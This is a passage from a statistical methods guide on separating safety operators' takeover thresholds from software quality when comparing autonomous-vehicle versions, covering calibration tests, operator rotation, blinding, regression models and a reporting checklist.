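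| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Acted in time in dangerous scenes | 34 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Acted in harmless scenes | 16 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Corrected hit rate | 0.841 | 0.549 |
| Corrected false-alarm rate | 0.204 | 0.056 |
| Sensitivity | 1.83 | 1.72 |
| Criterion | 0.83 | 1.59 |

For A, z(0.841) is 1.00 and z(0.204) is −0.83, which gives a sensitivity of 1.83 and a criterion of 0.83. The two operators distinguish dangerous situations from harmless ones about equally well, but B waits for much more apparent danger before taking over. If they kept these thresholds on the road, the invented vehicle from the earlier examples would have about 42 takeovers per 1,000 miles with A and 12 with B.

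The estimated difference in criterion is 0.76, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 1.3, and the small difference in sensitivity could easily be chance. Very patient operators are the hardest to measure. The formula gives a criterion of 2.5 for someone who never acts in 80 harmless scenes, but the data only show that the true value is probably above 1.8. Using harmless scenes that look alarming makes these operators easier to measure, because such scenes provoke more responses than ordinary driving does.

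Many papers measure the criterion from the midpoint between the two curves, as −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A scores −0.09 and B scores 0.74 on that scale, so a test report must state which scale it uses. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the midpoint measure to language models that must decide when to act.

That paper also fits a curve to a model's rate of yes answers as the evidence grows stronger. The curve's steepness corresponds to sensitivity, and the point where it crosses from no to yes corresponds to the criterion. A company could do the same with scenes of graded severity, for instance by showing the same approach with the car braking half a second later each time. In *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation*, Goodridge, Billington and colleagues (2021) used graded severity to test real responses. They made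 the automation fail silently at varying severities, and 50 drivers had to steer before the car left its lane.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers cannot be used to test the formulas' assumption that both kinds of impression follow normal curves of equal width. It helps to ask operators after each clip to rate from 1 to 6 how close they came to acting, because these ratings can be used to test the assumption.

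### What a video test and a staged event can miss

An operator watching a clip feels no deceleration and can't be hurt, so they may wait longer to take over than they would in a car. They also can't see to the side and don't know how the car has behaved that day.

The mix of scenes also matters because, under the rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best criterion depends on the proportion that are dangerous. In the example, a third of the scenes are dangerous, compared with about 1 percent of the worrying situations that the invented vehicle meets. With a sensitivity of 2, a rational operator's criterion would be almost 2 lower in the test than on the road. Real people probably shift much less, but the criterion from the test is still a poor estimate of the one they use at work, so the company should use the results to compare operators with one another, or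 one operator with their earlier self.

Scoring can also change an operator's threshold. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* describes a supervised-driving task in which participants lost points for braking while the system was working normally, which gave them a reason to wait before braking. A company testing its operators should not add rewards or penalties that they don't face on an ordinary shift.

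Response times add information, but a slow response can have more than one cause. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, many studies found that novice drivers spot hazards about as quickly as experienced ones, while others found that novices take longer to respond once they have seen them. With an eye tracker, the analyst can separate the time taken to see a hazard from the time spent deciding that it is serious enough to act on.

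In a car, timing should stop at the operator's first movement. Wang and Zhou found that drivers began to brake or steer before the assistance switched off in 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved either action. The gap was typically under a tenth of a second, but systems respond differently to a pedal, so two cars could log the same movement at different times.

Staged events on a closed course bring back the motion and some of the fear. The company might send a dummy pedestrian into the road or have engineers inject a fault. The first event surprises the operator, who then starts looking for the next one and acts early, so the measured criterion comes out too low.

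It is therefore better to hide one or two staged events among dozens of uneventful loops, in different places and on unannounced days. Operators should know that such events take place during the year. One or two events are far too few to estimate any one operator's hit rate, but across 20 operators they can show whether people who waited long in the video test also wait long in a car. *PADA-AD Test* describes a standardised course that could be a starting point. It measures responses to a car's request to take over and leaves distractor scenarios out of the average reaction time. A threshold test would have to score the harmless scenes too, since the criterion comes entirely from them.

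The company should repeat the calibration at the start, middle and end of the programme, with a different but equally difficult set of scenes each time. It should rotate the sets among operators so that an easy set can't look like a change in everyone's threshold. One person's criterion would have to move by more than half a unit to be distinguishable from noise. With 12 operators, the company would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of about 0.23, so it would probably detect the rise of 0.3 that nearly halved the takeover rate in the earlier example of growing trust.

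### Rotating operators across versions and sites

When every operator supervises every version, a cautious operator raises the takeover rate of all versions alike. The order in which operators supervise the versions needs as much care, because operators change with practice.

In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) had 43 people each use two versions of a Porsche speed-control system in a simulator, an ordinary one and one that learned from that driver's corrections. Drivers were overriding or adjusting the system for 55 percent of the driving time with the ordinary version and 23 percent with the learning version. Differences between people can't explain the fall, since the same people used both versions. Practice might explain part of it, because everyone used the ordinary version first on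 the same 4.5-kilometre route. The researchers acknowledge this problem, but they had to fix the order because the learning version needed the corrections drivers made to the ordinary one. A second group that used the ordinary version throughout would have shown how much interventions fall through familiarity alone.

In another simulator experiment, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), people on average drove faster and followed more closely as they gained practice over four drives. The analysis included each drive's position in the sequence, which separated this trend from the effect of the traffic.

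A balanced Latin square spreads such effects evenly. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025) used this kind of schedule to compare driving assistants in a simulator. For two software versions and two sites, it could look like this:

| Operators | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Old, north | New, north | New, south | Old, south |
| Group 2 | New, north | Old, south | Old, north | New, south |
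| Group 3 | Old, south | New, south | New, north | Old, north |
| Group 4 | New, south | Old, north | Old, south | New, north |

Each combination appears once in every week and directly follows each of the others once. Bad weather in one week and operators' growing trust therefore affect both versions. The schedule doesn't remove every carry-over effect. If the old version frightens operators and the new one reassures them, the first shift after a switch will still differ from later ones, so the analyst should check whether the result holds when those first shifts are excluded.

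The old version has to run again alongside the new one, even if the company already has a year of data on it. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding robot that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganised, the same program failed all 8 trials from the same starting positions. A new program tested only after the reorganisation would have faced a far harder task than the old one had.

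During the rotation, the company should not change its takeover policy, counting rule, bonuses or crew size. If a safety problem forces a change, the company should apply it to both versions on the same day and treat the following weeks as a separate period.

### Keeping operators unaware of the version

An operator who knows that the new software is running may trust it more, or watch it more nervously. Robot laboratories have developed several ways of preventing this:

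- For *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), researchers ran all the programs under test from one starting position, in random order, before moving to the next position. The operator did not know which program was running. Any drift in lighting, wear or the operator's attention therefore affected all programs about equally.
- *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) sets out a procedure in which a computer gives the programs aliases, shuffles the queue of trials and tells the operator what to run next. Operators can rest between groups of programs.
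- In the experiments for *SiMDex* (2026), a separate team of trained operators ran and scored the trials without knowing which method they were watching, and could halt the robot at any time.

The last paper's conclusion that such judgements "cannot be systematically biased toward either" method is too strong, because the robot's movements may reveal which version is running. To check this, the company can ask operators to guess the version after each shift. With two versions, operators guessing at random would rarely get more than 49 of 80 right. If operators get 60 right, they were able to tell the versions apart, and the company should report this.

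*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) compares five programs in 420 blind trials, arranged in 28 matched blocks with the order rotated. But the researchers ran most trials of two comparison programs later than those of the three main programs, on the same saved layouts. An operator who had become more patient by then would have treated the later programs differently, even without knowing their names.

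On public roads, hiding which version is running can endanger other people, for example when a test driver doesn't know that the new version handles roundabouts badly. One compromise is to brief every operator on the known weaknesses of both versions and ask them to expect any of these on every drive. If one version has a serious fault or a major untested change, operators should know when they are supervising it. The test is then no longer blind, so the company has to rely more on calibration and on measurements from the vehicle.

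### Two operators, two versions

Suppose operators A and B each drive 2,000 miles with each version, on the same routes, and record these takeovers:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 ÷ version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 80 | 64 | 0.80 |
| Operator B | 25 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Both | 105 | 84 | 0.80 |

If only A had tested version 1 and only B had tested version 2, the company would have seen takeovers fall from 80 to 20. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio is 0.15 to 0.41, so the fourfold improvement would have seemed certain. If the assignments had been reversed, takeovers would have risen from 25 to 64, and the company might have abandoned the better software.

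In the crossed test, each operator's takeover rate falls by 20 percent. A takes over 3.2 times as often as B with either version, and multiplying 3.2 by the real improvement factor of 1.25 gives the false fourfold improvement.

Even the 20 percent fall is uncertain. If takeovers are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/105 + 1/84), or 0.146. This gives a 95 percent interval for the ratio of about 0.60 to 1.07, which includes 1, or no improvement. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming a real 20 percent fall, the company would need about 354 takeovers with version 1 and 283 with version 2. At these rates, that means about 27,000 miles of driving instead of 8,000, and more if takeovers cluster.

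The interval also describes only these two people. It can't tell the company whether a third operator would see the same improvement.

### A model with an effect for each operator

With more operators, sites and unequal mileages, the analyst needs a regression model. The usual starting point is a Poisson model, which treats takeovers as random events that occur at some average rate:

log(expected takeovers) = log(miles) + a + b × version + s × site + u

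Here version is 0 for the old software and 1 for the new, and site is likewise 0 for one site and 1 for the other. The term log(miles) accounts for exposure, and u describes how readily each operator takes over compared with the average. The company wants e^b, the ratio of the new version's takeover rate to the old version's for the same operator at the same site. The data should have one row for each shift so that the analyst can add the hour, the week and the order of the versions to the model.

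A Poisson model assumes that the variance of takeover counts equals their mean. Takeovers often come in bursts, which makes the variance larger and the model's intervals too narrow. A negative binomial model allows for this larger variance, which it sets to mean + mean²/k. If shifts average 4 takeovers and k is 2, the variance is 12 instead of 4.

Repeated observations of the same people also widen the uncertainty. Wang and Zhou found that the time left until impact fell further after the takeover in 78.5 percent of their 2,031 cases. The uncertainty interval is 75.6 to 80.9 percent when it allows for several cases coming from the same driver, but would be about 76.7 to 80.3 percent if every case were treated as independent. The 2,031 cases therefore provided as much information as about 930 independent ones.

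The operator term, u, can be large. In the experiment on driving near automated trucks, stable differences between drivers accounted for 52 to 61 percent of the variance in the main driving measures. The road layout, the share of automated trucks and the order of the drives together accounted for 2 to 10 percent. The participants were ordinary drivers driving manually, so the figures don't carry over directly to safety operators, but they suggest that differences between operators could easily hide a difference between versions.

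Analysts commonly treat u as a varying effect, assuming that operators' values follow a normal curve around zero and estimating the curve's width from the data. Two or three operators are too few for that, so it is safer to give each one a separate constant. The estimate for the version then comes entirely from comparing each operator's results across versions.

The equation also assumes that operator and version effects multiply, so that an update cuts everyone's takeovers by the same percentage. The earlier example of the parked van shows that this assumption can fail. When engineers made the car brake sooner, the cautious operator's takeovers fell from 100 to 1, while the patient operator's stayed at 1. An average of the two effects would describe neither operator, and it would change whenever the company hired more cautious operators.

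The analyst can allow for this by letting the version effect vary by operator as well, but that takes a lot of data. In the example with A and B, both operators have an observed ratio of 0.80, but the counts are so small that B's true ratio could be anywhere from half to twice A's. Some evidence suggests that people differ mostly in level. In the truck experiment, drivers did not differ detectably in how their following distance changed with the traffic, and Jiang and colleagues found no sign that the gap between novices and experienced people depended on the tunnel. Both tests could have missed moderate differences.

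### When each company has its own operators

If each company uses only its own operators, the model can't separate the vehicles' effects from the operators', no matter how many miles they drive. Suppose company X's operators all take over twice as readily as company Y's. The data would look exactly the same if the operators were alike and X's vehicle were twice as bad.

If the model includes a varying effect for each operator, the software will usually print an estimate anyway. The model assumes that the operator effects at both companies come from one population with an average of zero, so it attributes the entire difference between the companies to the vehicles. The output looks the same as it would for a crossed test, so a reader has to check which operators drove which vehicles.

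Two companies can separate differences between their operators from differences between their vehicles by having several operators from each company learn to supervise the other's vehicle. Operators should come from both companies because each will be new to one of the vehicles, and the comparison should wait until they have some experience with it.

If the companies refuse, the analyst can still report how large a difference between operators would erase the result. Take the misleading version of the example, in which A recorded 80 takeovers with version 1 and B recorded 20 with version 2. The conclusion depends on how much more often A would take over in the same car:

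| A's rate in the same car, compared with B's | Takeovers with version 2, compared with version 1 |
|---|---|
| Equal | 75% lower |
| 2 times as high | 50% lower |
| 3.2 times as high | 20% lower |
| 4 times as high | No difference |
| 5 times as high | 25% higher |

For operators alone to produce takeover rates of 40 and 10 per 1,000 miles in the invented vehicle, their criteria would have to differ by a little over 0.8. The calibration test found a difference of 0.76 between A and B, with an interval that extends to 1.3, so the operators could account for all of the apparent improvement. If the test had found a difference of 0.1, with a narrow interval, most of the improvement would remain after accounting for the operators.

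Without a shared calibration, an analyst might look at how much operators vary within each company. Suppose the operators' log takeover rates have a standard deviation of 0.6 and each company has ten operators. Luck in hiring alone could then make one company's takeover rate up to about 1.7 times the other's. This estimate doesn't account for differences in the companies' training or instructions.

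### Measurements that don't depend on the decision to take over

Vehicles also record how close they came to other road users and how hard they braked. A common measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. Another is the braking needed to avoid a crash. If the vehicle ahead is moving at constant speed, this is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. A car closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 20 metres ahead has 2 seconds left and needs to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared.

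*TreeIRL* (2025), a study of four driving programs from the self-driving company Motional, reports takeovers together with measurements from the car's log. All four ran on public roads in Las Vegas with an experienced safety driver.

| Program | Autonomous miles | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per harsh braking event in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.43 | 4.29 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 87.9 | 6.76 | 4.88 |
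| MCTS | 115.8 | 7.68 | 8.91 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.89 | 9.59 |

TreeIRL drove 12.5 times as far as DriveIRL between takeovers, but only 2.2 times as far between harsh braking events. Compared with MCTS, it drove 2.3 times as far between takeovers, but only 8 percent further between harsh braking events. The researchers attribute part of TreeIRL's large lead on the road to the safety drivers' subjective judgement. When they replayed the takeovers in simulation, a substantial number did not end in a collision.

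The researchers also mention that safety drivers often brake suddenly when they take over, which adds to the program's total in the braking column. DriveIRL had about 45 takeovers and 15 harsh braking events, so the drivers could have caused many of those events. An analyst should separate braking by the system from braking by the operator.

A takeover also cuts the measurement short. If a cautious operator brakes with 4 seconds left, nobody learns whether the car would have come within 1 second of a crash. A fleet with such operators will appear to keep a greater distance. Including the seconds after the takeover doesn't solve this, because the closest approach then depends on the human's braking. In Wang and Zhou's data, the average time to collision in takeovers with braking was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

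Statisticians call such cut-off measurements censored. The standard methods for handling them usually assume that the events cut short would have turned out like the rest. That assumption is probably false here, because operators take over in the situations that look worst.

A more reliable approach is to count something that happens before even the most cautious operator acts. If no operator takes over until the time to collision is 4 seconds or less, the analyst can compare how often each version lets it fall below 5 seconds. Every operator lets the car reach that mark, so their thresholds can't affect the count. But a 5-second gap is often harmless, so a version that reaches it more often may still be just as good at avoiding crashes.

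The vehicle's own sensors can also miss the most important failures. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which the car was rapidly closing on something ahead. In about 30 percent of them, the recorded data omitted the vehicle visible on video, showed it late or did not match the video. Time to collision calculated from those data would have made the situation look safer than it was. For a serious comparison, the company should fit a separate sensor or have people check the video.

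Staged tests can remove the operator's decision to take over. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* grades each situation by the minimum braking the vehicle needs to avoid a collision and tests the riskier situations more densely. The vehicle attempts each case three times and fails if it collides in any attempt. The result doesn't depend on when an operator would take over, as long as the targets can be hit without harm and the operator has no reason to intervene. Staged tests cover only the situations their designers thought of, so they work best alongside road data.

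### What a test report should state

A reader needs at least the following to judge a difference between two takeover rates:

1. **The definition of a takeover**, the written safety rule, and the date of any change to either.
2. **Takeovers and exposure for each operator, version and site.** Hand-backs by the software need their own column. Totals alone would hide the problem in the example with A and B.
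3. **How the company assigned operators**, including the order in which they supervised the versions and anyone who left partway through.
4. **The takeover policy and incentives** in force, with the dates of any briefings.
5. **Whether operators knew the version**, and how often they guessed it correctly.
6. **The calibration results** from each round, with the number of scenes, the hit and false-alarm counts, and the scale used for the criterion.
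7. **The ratio between the versions with its interval**, the model behind it, and how the analyst allowed for repeated takeovers by the same people.
8. **The difference between operators that would erase the result**, next to the difference that the calibration found.
9. **At least one measurement that doesn't depend on the decision to take over**, with the rule for events that a takeover cut short.
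10. **Missed hazards.** The report should say how many hours of driving without takeovers reviewers watched, how they chose those hours, and what they found.
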